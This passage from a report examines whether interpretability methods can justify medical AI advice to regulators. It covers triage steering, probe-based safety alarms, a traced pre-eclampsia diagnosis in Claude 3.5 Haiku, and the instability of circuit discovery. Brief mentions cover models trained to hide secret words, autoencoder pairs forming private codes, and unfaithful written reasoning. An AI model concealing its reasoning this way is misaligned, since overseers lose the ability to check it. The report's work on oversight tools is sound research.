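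| Qwen: strengthen 20 autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: truthfulness vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: truthfulness vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the cases the physician wrote. Turning off the hazard concepts worked better than turning them up, which is odd if the concepts' names are accurate. Changing random concepts worked about as well. Nearly all of Steerling's concept values were close to zero, so most of the model's computation probably happened outside the concepts.

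For Qwen, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the 20 strongest to their average level in cases Qwen had caught, and then to twice that level. Neither change corrected any errors or introduced new ones. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But the autoencoder was also weak. They trained it on only 62,662 activations, compared with 34.7 million for MAIRA-2, and it was not very sparse, with 1,455 features active at a time. An intervention that never properly took effect would give the same result, so this is poor evidence against steering with a good autoencoder.

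The other two methods pushed Qwen's activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for caught ones. Activation patching did this at layer 22 and the "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23. The vector at strength 10 gave the best result, a net gain of 15 caught hazards, but Qwen still missed 60 of the 79 hazards it had originally missed.

Even this result may be too optimistic. The researchers calculated the vector from the same 144 hazards they then tried to correct, and they ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. The published counts also cover only hazards. A change that made Qwen recommend urgent care more readily would fix some misses, but it could also send more healthy people to hospital.

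Steering has modestly improved accuracy on other medical tasks. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright strengthened features associated with reasoning words in an 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.7% on medical exam questions and from 70.8% to 73.9% on questions about research abstracts. Two reviewers agreed on labels for the top 15 features, including a group labelled as relating to following protocols. However, the researchers compared steering these features with no steering, not with steering random features, so the gains don't confirm the labels.

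*PSF-Med* (2026) offers a more useful example for a maker. It examined why MedGemma, Google's medical model, changes some answers when the same question is worded differently, and found a feature associated with the wording. Limiting that feature reduced the changed answers by 31% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The maker can use this feature to find and partly repair a fault, though a doctor doesn't need to see it.

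### A feature can be active without driving the answer

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked at when medical features are active. They gave 60 triage cases to three open models, asking once for a free-text answer and once for a choice of four options lettered A to D. The features that responded to medical content were active while the models read the case, but in every case they were inactive just before the model chose a letter.

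A probe for emergencies showed a similar decline. On the case text, its area under the curve was between 0.95 and 1.00 in all three models. Just before the answer letter, it was 0.87 in the smaller Gemma model, 0.84 in the larger one and 0.53 in Qwen3-8B, which is close to chance. Removing or steering answer-format features in the smaller Gemma changed at most two of its 60 answers.

Clinical information must still have reached the answer by some route, because the larger Gemma chose an acceptable letter in 82% of cases. The test could have missed that route, since the researchers selected only three medical features per layer and their autoencoders left about 14% of the activations unexplained in the Gemma models and 34% in Qwen. The safe conclusion is that a reviewer can learn very little from a feature's activity during reading about whether the feature affected the answer.

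Suppose Ruth's software has a correctly named "weak kidneys" feature. When the software reads her test result, the feature becomes active and the screen lists it under "factors considered". The software recommends nitrofurantoin anyway, because nothing later in the computation uses the feature. Her doctor would naturally assume that the software had taken Ruth's kidneys into account and judged the drug suitable. The doctor might then skip a check she would have made without the list. A "sepsis risk" feature on a hospital screen could mislead in the same way.

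Such a feature isn't part of the basis for a recommendation under the US exemption, and giving it as a reason in the instructions would breach the AI Act's rule that instructions be correct. A maker should list a feature as a reason only if removing it changes the recommendation more than removing comparable random features does.

That test should also cover the individual patient whose biopsy is being graded, because averages over 100 biopsies don't show what determined one grade. Zafeiriou and colleagues' system can show what influenced the result for a single region of tissue. In one example, removing the cribriform features lowered the probability of pattern 4 by 0.61. A pathologist could understand that result and look at the glands herself. The screen would also need to show her when much of the evidence comes from unnamed features.

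The same caution applies to audits for bias. Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs* describes using a sparse autoencoder to reveal racial associations in language models. In the triage study, hundreds of Steerling's concepts were more active for some racial or ethnic groups than others, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. An association like this gives an auditor good reason to test whether changing the patient's stated race changes the advice, but it doesn't prove that the advice is biased.

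### Using a probe as a warning signal

*Interpretability without actionability* suggests leaving the model's answer unchanged and using the probe as a separate safety monitor. If the probe detected a hazard but the model's answer was reassuring, the software would send the case to a person.

An alarm is a better idea than steering. It only has to be right often enough to be useful, while an explanation has to describe the model's computation accurately. The alarm can work even if the model didn't use the hazard information or nobody can name the pattern. A maker can test it like any other diagnostic test, by counting the hazards it catches and the false alarms it raises.

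False alarms would matter because hazards are uncommon in practice: only 6% of the real messages in the study contained one. If a clinic received 1,000 messages, 60 of them hazardous, a probe that caught 95% of hazards and wrongly flagged 5% of the other messages would catch 57 hazards and raise 47 false alarms. Slightly more than half of its warnings would be right, which would be a good result for a triage service. But the study's real messages contained only 12 hazards, far too few to show that a probe could achieve this.

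The maker should also compare the probe with a simple classifier that reads only the message, because the probe is worth the extra trouble only if it catches hazards that the classifier misses. The probe's high score at the earliest layer suggests that the classifier might do nearly as well. The classifier would also be cheaper, would work with a language model whose internals the maker can't access, and wouldn't need retraining whenever the supplier updated that model. It would be more independent of the model too, since a probe can't detect a hazard that left no trace in the model's activations.

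Fraile Navarro and colleagues say that features like theirs would need calibration on new cases, robustness checks, evidence that they track missed emergencies, and a prospective study before anyone used them as a clinical monitor. The triage probe needs the same work.

A probe alarm would not help a product qualify for the US exemption, because no doctor could review its basis, a weighted sum of 3,584 unlabelled numbers. The maker would have to take the same route as the Sepsis ImmunoScore and show with clinical results that the alarm works.

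## A traced diagnosis of pre-eclampsia inside a language model

Attribution graphs are meant to show the steps a model took from a patient's symptoms to its advice, which a list of active features doesn't show. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made one for a medical question they put to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

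The prompt described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The question was which other symptom a doctor should ask about if they could ask about only one. Claude's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria", which means protein in the urine.

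Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure. The prompt did not name the condition. The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe two ways a model could have reached the answer. It might have learned that texts with these words often go on to mention vision. Or it might have identified the disease first and then retrieved its other symptoms, as a doctor would.

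Lindsey and colleagues found the second route. Some of Claude's active features responded most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", some to its symptoms, and others to any discussion of the condition. Pregnancy features contributed most to activating these pre-eclampsia features, followed by features for high blood pressure. The abdominal pain, headache and liver results contributed less. Features for diseases of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can cause similar pain, were also active. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for vision problems and proteinuria, and these led to the two answers.

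When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off too. Claude's most likely answer became "decreased appetite", a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

Claude also named pre-eclampsia in the rationale it wrote after its answer, so its explanation matched the trace, unlike its explanation of how it added 36 and 59. But the passage that Lindsey and colleagues quote does not mention gallbladder disease or show which findings counted most.

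### From prompt to attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make such a graph. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or parts of words), and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The neurons in the MLPs are hard to interpret, so the researchers train a substitute called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates the calculation that turns an MLP's input into its output instead of rebuilding an activation. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

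The *replacement model*, which is the original model with a transcoder in place of its MLPs, is an imperfect copy. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. For Claude, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%.

To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy with *error nodes*. Each error node is the difference between what the real MLP produced at one point and what the transcoder produced there. They also give the copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine which words it draws information from, and hold them fixed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But nobody can interpret an error node, and the graph shows nothing leading into it, so the graph can't show where any reasoning that passes through one came from.

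The next step is to calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. Invented figures for a single pre-eclampsia feature might look like this:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
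| Pregnancy | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| High blood pressure | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Raised liver enzymes | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Headache | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Error node | | | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 4.0, which is the feature's activation if it exceeds the feature's threshold. Half of the total comes from the pregnancy, and an eighth comes from a source that nobody can identify.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They estimate a feature's influence on the answer by multiplying the shares of input along each path and adding the results. If pregnancy supplied 50% of the input to the pre-eclampsia feature, and that feature supplied 60% of the input to "visual disturbances", pregnancy's influence along that path would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, while the share of behaviour the graph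 explains falls by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain.

Analysts then label the remaining features and group those that play a similar role. The box marked "preeclampsia" in the published diagram stands for several features. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of suppression, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

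### What the suppression test establishes

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the features' values in Claude itself and looked at the new answer.

The result is good evidence that the pre-eclampsia features affected the answer. Suppressing random features might also have changed the answer, and the case study doesn't report that comparison. But suppressing random features would probably not have produced a typical question about the other diagnosis in the graph.

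The test is less precise than the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually change several features at once, choose the layers where the effect is largest, and check only the direction of the resulting change. They found that the replacement model predicted a change's effects fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew over further layers.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a more demanding test on a geography question. Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they replaced its Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". The medical equivalent would be to replace the pre-eclampsia features with features for meningitis and see whether Claude asks about a rash. For the pregnant patient, they report suppressing features but not replacing them. They don't report suppressing the pregnancy or blood pressure features,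 so the evidence for the first half of the path comes from the graph alone. Anyone could partly check that half from outside the model by removing the pregnancy from the prompt.

If suppression had left the answer unchanged, the result would have been hard to interpret, because the model might have reached the same answer by another route. Queloz and Beckmann describe experiments on an older model, GPT-2 Small, in which later components took over the function of one that researchers had suppressed.

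The transcoder may also simplify the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model whose logic is known, and shows that transcoders could turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of single steps, which gave the right output but hid the real path. This fault would be more likely to hide an intermediate diagnosis than to invent one, so it weakens the pre-eclampsia finding only slightly. If a graph contains no diagnosis, though, the analyst can't conclude that the model skipped that step.

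### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they chose to publish are successes, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. They also call the pre-eclampsia case simple, with "textbook" symptoms.

The paper describes three other medical prompts more briefly. In one, a woman had a sudden severe headache at the gym, and Claude suggested asking about neck stiffness. The graph included features for bleeding around the brain, which was a sensible concern, but also features for meningitis, which was unlikely. In another, a young woman had a fever, confusion and a stiff neck, and meningitis features led Claude to ask about a rash.

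The third patient was a man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Claude suggested asking about chest pain. Its heart failure features received input from the swollen ankles, as they should. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also supported the answer but received only weak input from any symptom in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues thought chest pain was an excellent thing to ask about but couldn't tell whether Claude had weighed the two conditions against each other. They concluded that the model often combines logical steps with many rules of thumb, some less clinically sound than others.

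The graphs also can't explain why the model's attention draws on one part of the text rather than another. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that information came from the letter B, but not how the model identified 1945, option B, as the right answer. Many medical exam questions have this format. Software that retrieves guidelines would have the same problem, because a graph might show that a recommendation drew on a particular passage without showing why the model used that passage rather than the exception in the next one.

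Third, the graph omits inactive features by default. If Ruth Ellison had weak kidneys and her software still recommended nitrofurantoin, the cause might be a kidney feature that should have become active and didn't. The analyst would have to suspect that feature and add it to the graph.

Tracing is also limited by the amount of work it takes. Anthropic reported a few hours per prompt, but for prompts about as short as this one, which had 44 words. Each graph also explains only one token of the answer. Ruth's record could run to thousands of words, and her doctor might receive a paragraph of advice.

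### Automation and other models

Other groups can now do this work without access to Claude by using *circuit-tracer*, a free tool that builds and tests attribution graphs for models with public weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text, although human experts still work out the final circuit.

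Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that grouping features by hand takes one to two hours per graph. They used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the features for three to six cents for a graph of about 80 features and 61 cents for one of about 585. It found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. In automatic tests, its groups were at least as easy to interpret as groups made by people.

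This removes much of the labour, but the questions were simple and the traced model, Gemma-2-2B, was small. The grouping program also ignored how the features were connected. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about. In medicine, a label such as "liver problem" might cover both pre-eclampsia and gallstones, which a doctor needs to tell apart.

Two other projects automate the work differently. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts, while *ADAG* (2026) traces, groups and describes the circuit in one process. If graphs took little effort to produce, a manufacturer could trace thousands of cases and look for patterns, and an assessor would learn more from those than from one carefully drawn example.

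*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) found dedicated internal representations of clinical concepts in all eleven open models it examined, so Claude's pre-eclampsia features are unlikely to be unique to Claude. But the triage experiments in *Interpretability without actionability* showed that a maker who can locate a concept can't necessarily use it to correct errors. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing to find written reasoning that doesn't match the model's computation. OncoFlow would need this check for the reasoning it shows to cancer specialists.

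### Internal states in plain words

A doctor would find a sentence easier to read than a graph. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and a second model rebuilds the activation from that description. Training rewards the describing model more the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals for three Claude models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually had the right theme but could contain false details, such as naming a king the text never mentioned. They therefore looked for repeated themes in the descriptions and confirmed important findings by other methods.

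One of their tests resembles suppression. A description suggested that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that rebuilding an activation from a description doesn't show that the description is true. The text only has to identify the activation, much as the number on a hospital wristband identifies a patient without describing her illness. They accept that edits like the one to the rhyme show that an internal state affects the output, but not that the description of that state is correct. They also worry that regulators will treat these descriptions as testimony from the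 model, or treat a description that mentions no problem as proof that there is none.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) supports the objection with an experiment that trained pairs of models in an artificial setting where the true content of each activation was known. The pairs consistently developed private codes, false wording that the second model needed to rebuild the activation. A description of the pregnant patient might similarly include "low platelets" because the phrase helps to rebuild the activation. A doctor could catch that mistake by checking the patient's record, but she has no record of the model's internal reasoning against which to check the rest of the description.

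Activation oracles instead answer questions about another model's activations. They can recover secret words from models trained to hide them, according to *Activation Oracles* (2025). An analyst could ask which diagnosis the activations point to and get an answer in seconds. But *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that oracles don't indicate how certain their answers are and often answer when their confidence is low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts after further training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, questions whether LatentQA, a related method, works on activations unlike those it was trained on.

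These methods are more useful for raising suspicions than for explaining advice. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions reveal information that a model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of someone writing in English. A manufacturer could look for similar inferences about a patient's ethnicity or income, then change those details in the record to see whether the advice changes.

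### The trace against Criterion 4

Suppose a company wanted to use the pre-eclampsia trace to show that a doctor can independently review the basis for Claude's suggestion.

The trace identifies most of the inputs about the patient and, unlike a plain list, shows that the pregnancy and blood pressure mattered most. However, the inputs Lindsey and colleagues describe do not include nausea or the woman's age. Those facts may have had little influence, or the graph may have missed their influence. The FDA also wants software to point out missing information. Nobody had tested this woman's urine for protein, and a graph of active features would not normally reveal that the test was missing.

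The trace does best at showing the logic applied to this patient. It goes from her findings to a diagnosis, and from the diagnosis to another symptom, as an obstetrician's reasoning would. The suppression experiment supports the step from diagnosis to symptom.

The trace fails completely on sources. Claude learned about pre-eclampsia from its training data, and the graph can't be used to identify a guideline or study, let alone its date. The company could add a link to a current guideline, but the doctor would then be reviewing a source that the trace doesn't connect to the answer.

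A clinician could understand the simplified diagram because its labels are ordinary medical terms, but the full graph would be useless to her. Her review would not be fully independent, because she would be relying on the analysts' labels.

Reading the simplified diagram might take a minute, but producing it could take a few hours, which is too long for this patient. Systolic blood pressure above 160 in pregnancy usually needs urgent treatment, so the FDA would probably consider the software time-critical and exclude it from the exemption, however good the explanation was.

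For a less urgent case, the company might translate the trace into a few lines: "The pregnancy and blood pressure suggest pre-eclampsia, so ask about her vision. Gallbladder disease is another possibility. We could not trace all of the software's reasoning."

The translation can leave out layers, feature numbers and connection weights. It has to keep the order of importance, because an unranked list of five findings would make the liver result look as important as the pregnancy. It also has to keep the competing diagnosis, so the doctor has something to investigate if the first one is wrong. The screen still needs to state that some of the reasoning was not traced. The company should record which links it tested by intervention and which it only inferred from the graph.

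The translation must not add medical reasons that aren't in the trace. For example, the graph doesn't show that Claude treated the raised liver enzymes as a sign that pre-eclampsia was affecting the patient's liver, so the translation can't say that, even though a doctor reasonably might. If a language model writes the translation, the company has to check every clause against the graph. Otherwise, the doctor may get a plausible explanation that the trace doesn't support. If the doctor adds a urine result and runs the software again, the old explanation no longer applies.

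### A sound path and a right recommendation

The trace is evidence of how Claude chose its question, but judging whether it was the right question takes medical knowledge. Visual disturbances are a recognised warning sign of severe pre-eclampsia, so asking about them makes sense. But the woman could still have the disease without them, and she would need urine and blood tests whatever she answered. She could not report Claude's second choice, proteinuria, as a symptom, because detecting it takes a urine test.

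A good recommendation can also come from an unclear path, as with the question about chest pain. Conversely, a model might reason sensibly from a patient's findings to pre-eclampsia when she actually has gallstones. To find out how often the advice is right, a manufacturer needs to compare it with guidelines and patient outcomes, as Prenosis did for its sepsis score.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that such a track record is not enough for an unusual patient. A model could score 95% on a diagnostic test by using shortcuts, and the doctor would not know whether her patient resembled the cases the model got right. She needs to know something about how the model reached its answer. In their view, the pre-eclampsia trace supports trusting the model only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

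An accurate model may still be relying on a shortcut. But the doctor in this example could judge the suggested question herself, because pre-eclampsia is a standard diagnosis for a pregnant woman with these findings. A trace would be more valuable for a confusing patient with a long record, but the method is least likely to produce a clear trace in such a case.

One prompt is weak evidence even for local trust. Pregnancy was the strongest input to the pre-eclampsia features, which is medically reasonable but could also mean that the model activates them for almost any pregnant woman who is unwell. A manufacturer could test this with a prompt describing a patient who is 30 weeks pregnant and has the same abdominal pain, but whose blood pressure is normal and whose scan report shows gallstones. If the pre-eclampsia features still dominated, the path that looked like a doctor's reasoning would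 be partly a shortcut from pregnancy to pre-eclampsia.

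## Whether two analysts would find the same circuit

One team traced the pre-eclampsia answer with its own transcoder and its own rules for trimming the graph. An assessor reading such a trace in a technical file would want to know whether a second analyst, working independently on the same model, would reach the same account. Researchers have mostly studied this question on an older kind of circuit, made of a model's own components instead of learned features.

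### How analysts look for a circuit

A standard test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which a model should complete with "Mary". To find the circuit responsible, an analyst treats the model as a set of components joined by edges, each of which carries one component's output to a later one. The search has five steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record its activations.
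2. Run it on an altered sentence with three unrelated names, so that "Mary" is no longer the answer.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give one edge the value it had in the altered run.
4. Measure how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls.
5. Do the same for the other edges, and keep those that make more difference than a chosen cut-off.

Suppose a model normally scores "Mary" 3.0 points above "John". Replacing the value on one edge reduces the gap to 1.2, and replacing it on another reduces the gap to 2.9. If an edge must reduce the gap by at least 0.5 to belong to the circuit, only the first edge qualifies, but with a cut-off of 0.05, both do.

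Researchers call this removal or replacement of activity *ablation*. Testing every edge is slow, so many tools estimate all the effects at once by multiplying each edge's gradient by the change in its value. Ruth Ellison's toy network showed that this estimate can miss something that matters, because its gradient can be zero.

The cut-off is only one of the analyst's choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists several others, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, whether to do so at every word, and how to score the result. It compares seven earlier studies, no two of which used the same method. The original study of the "Mary" circuit reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Under other reasonable methods, the same circuit scored below 0% or above 100%.

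Some of these choices change what the analyst is testing. If the analyst replaces activity with zeros, the circuit has to include the parts the model uses to predict that a name comes next. If the analyst uses average activity from similar sentences, that information is preserved, so the circuit can leave those parts out. An analyst studying Ruth's software would face the same problem. She could alter the record to show a different recent antibiotic in place of trimethoprim, or no antibiotic. The second comparison would also pick up edges that respond to any recent antibiotic. Neither comparison is wrong, but they could produce different circuits.

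### One sentence task, analysed 15,840 ways

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how these choices would affect a regulatory filing. The study used the "Mary" task and GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs and, in the form Mahale analysed, 32,491 edges. Mahale varied seven choices, took every option from published software, and fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

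The plan had 18,480 combinations of settings, which Mahale calls specifications. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, and the remaining 7,561 produced a result.

Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement for the AI Act's technical documentation. In the main version, each statement gives the part of the model where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The code produced nine different statements.

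The *flip rate* is the chance that two specifications picked at random give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of specifications and n is the number that gave a particular statement, with the sum taken over all the statements. If ten analysts examined a model and five answered "early", three "late" and two "middle", then

F = 1 − (5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1) / (10×9) = 1 − 28/90 ≈ 0.69

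Two of these analysts would disagree 69% of the time.

Mahale also proposes that a manufacturer be allowed to file a statement only if it covers at least 95%, 90% or 80% of the specifications, depending on how much disagreement the assessor tolerates. "Early" covers only 50% in the example, so it fails. The 80% threshold is lenient. If eight analysts had said "early" and two "late", "early" would pass, even though two analysts picked at random from the ten would disagree 36% of the time.

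GPT-2 small failed by a wide margin. The statements differed across 73.2% of pairs, and the commonest covered 41.1% of specifications. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% of their edges or fewer. Making everyone agree on one setting helped only modestly:

| Choice that everyone makes the same way | Flip rate that remains |
|---|---|
| How to score the finished circuit (the evaluation metric) | 59.4% |
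| What replaces the ablated activity | 70.1% |
| How to score each edge | 70.2% |
| The threshold for circuit size | 70.7% |
| How to alter the sentences | 70.9% |
| The wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The most common statement was "early layers, distributed", and the next, at 28.5%, was "late layers, sparse". These contradict each other, because the first attributes the behaviour to many components near the start of the model and the second to a few near the end. For an engineer repairing the behaviour, the file she had read would determine which end of the network she started at.

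### How much of the disagreement is about size

Much of this contradiction comes from comparing very large circuits with very small ones. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and every circuit with at least 5,000 edges led to the same statement, "early layers, distributed". These large circuits account for nearly 90% of that statement's appearances.

Differences in circuit size also distort the 4% overlap. In almost a quarter of all pairs, one circuit has 10 edges and the other is at least 500 times as large. Even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, their overlap could not exceed 0.2%.

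Mahale also reports a fairer comparison, which removes size from the statement and compares only circuits of equal size. The location alone still flipped on 27.1% of pairs. Random circuits of the same sizes flipped on 38.2%, so circuit discovery does find something real, but 27.1% is above the 20% limit that Mahale had set in advance.

Disagreement varied with circuit size. Circuits of 2,000 edges or fewer gave conflicting statements in 34% to 58% of equal-sized pairs, while larger ones never disagreed. The agreement among large circuits means little, because random selections of that size also always produced a single statement. A 10,000-edge circuit also includes almost a third of the model, which makes it too large to explain much. The smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, little better than guessing between two names, and a third of the 7,561 results came from circuits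 of just 10 edges. A competent analyst would probably refuse to file a circuit that can't do the task, so the 73.2% overstates how much careful analysts would disagree.

Almost no specifications that used comprehensiveness, one of the four evaluation metrics, were discarded, compared with 63% to 78% for each of the other three. Comprehensiveness therefore accounted for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%.

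Mahale devised the mapping from circuits to statements. The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77% when the boundaries between size classes changed, but no regulator has asked for a statement about early or late layers, and a doctor or notified body could do little with one. Mahale also tried a version for the person affected by a decision, which begins with the part of the input that mattered most. The simplest form of this version allowed only two possible statements, and the statements still differed for 39.5% of pairs.

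Mahale's evidence is limited to one small model and one task. Mahale had planned to repeat the work on Pythia-160m but had not done so when the paper appeared. Other evidence suggests that circuits are no more consistent in newer models. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit discovery on resampled data and found that circuits varied more in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small. None of this work tested attribution graphs like the pre-eclampsia one. Building those graphs avoids some of the choices above but adds others, such as how to train the transcoder.

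### Different circuits that do the same work

A model may contain several routes that do the same job. A search that removes unnecessary edges has to keep one route and drop another, and a tiny difference in the data can change which one it keeps. Two analysts might then draw different diagrams of the same mechanism.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found good evidence that circuits that look different can reflect the same mechanism. They used a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common words for some and rarer words for others. Differences between the circuits suggested that the models handled rare words separately, but edges found with one group of words also worked for the others. In every model except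 the smallest, a core of edges shared by most of the groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also built small models that used two mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

Mahale's reply is that the circuits in the filing study were not interchangeable. Pairs of them agreed on 60.3% of test sentences about whether the circuit got the answer right, but 59.7% agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, puts this at

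κ = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If two circuits did the same computation, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because circuits that mostly guess will agree only by chance regardless of what the model does. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the large, accurate circuits, but those made few mistakes to compare. The search methods also differed, as Mahale used quick gradient estimates, while Bayat Makou and colleagues removed edges one at a time and tested the result. On their larger models, circuits found by a gradient method recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for circuits of matching size from the slower search. Both results could be right. A careful search with fixed settings may find interchangeable circuits, while searching across the full range of published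 settings also turns up many that don't work.

Even if two circuits are interchangeable, an assessor who is told "early layers" by one analyst and "late layers" by another still has two incompatible documents. The manufacturer would have to show that the circuits can replace each other, and then in the filing describe only what they share.

### When several explanations are all correct

Better data and stricter settings may never narrow the choice to one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Several methods give the right answer every time. For example, the network could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Or it could check for the first input without the second and for the second without the first,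 and accept either.

The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each could be interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 consistent ways on average. Larger networks had even more explanations, though networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

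These are toy networks, and nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model. In their later study, Méloux and colleagues point out that some of the instability in a large model may be noise that better methods could remove, so instability doesn't prove that the model has many equally valid explanations. Still, the toy result shows that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being the only one that does.

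Finding different circuits may not matter if the explanation is good enough for its purpose. Méloux and colleagues discuss this practical view, which requires an explanation to predict what the model will do or let someone control it. A developer repairing Ruth's software could accept any circuit that leads to a reliable repair. A manufacturer that tells an assessor "this is how the software decides" is claiming more than that the circuit is useful for prediction or control.

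### Attempts to make circuits more stable

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Their method runs circuit discovery many times on random subsets of the example data and keeps only the components that nearly every run includes. It guarantees, with high confidence, that those decisions would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples:

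r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Here p is the chance of leaving out each example, τ is the share of runs that must agree, and the brackets mean rounding down. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, then r is 5. The resulting circuits were smaller and often more accurate than ordinary ones.

The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not to the metric or the ablation method. In Mahale's grid, the sample of prompts mattered least. In one image model, the method also dropped a bird detector from the circuit for "African crocodile" because the detector was unstable. If a chest X-ray model relied on the portable-machine marker only some of the time, the method might leave that fault out of the circuit and hide it from an auditor.

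Differences in wording are harder to deal with. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) presents a scoring method that produced circuits at least as stable under resampling as those from the usual method. But when Wu and colleagues put the same grammar task into different sentence templates, GPT-2 small used two groups of circuits with almost no overlap. The researchers doubt that a single circuit can be found for a whole task. Other studies found smaller effects. In the later study by Méloux and colleagues, circuits still overlapped by about 80% on average after paraphrasing. Wording also made little difference to Mahale's statements, but Mahale tried only two versions. Doctors can describe a bladder infection in far more than two ways, so a manufacturer would need to test notes from many clinics.

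### An audit that turns on the metric

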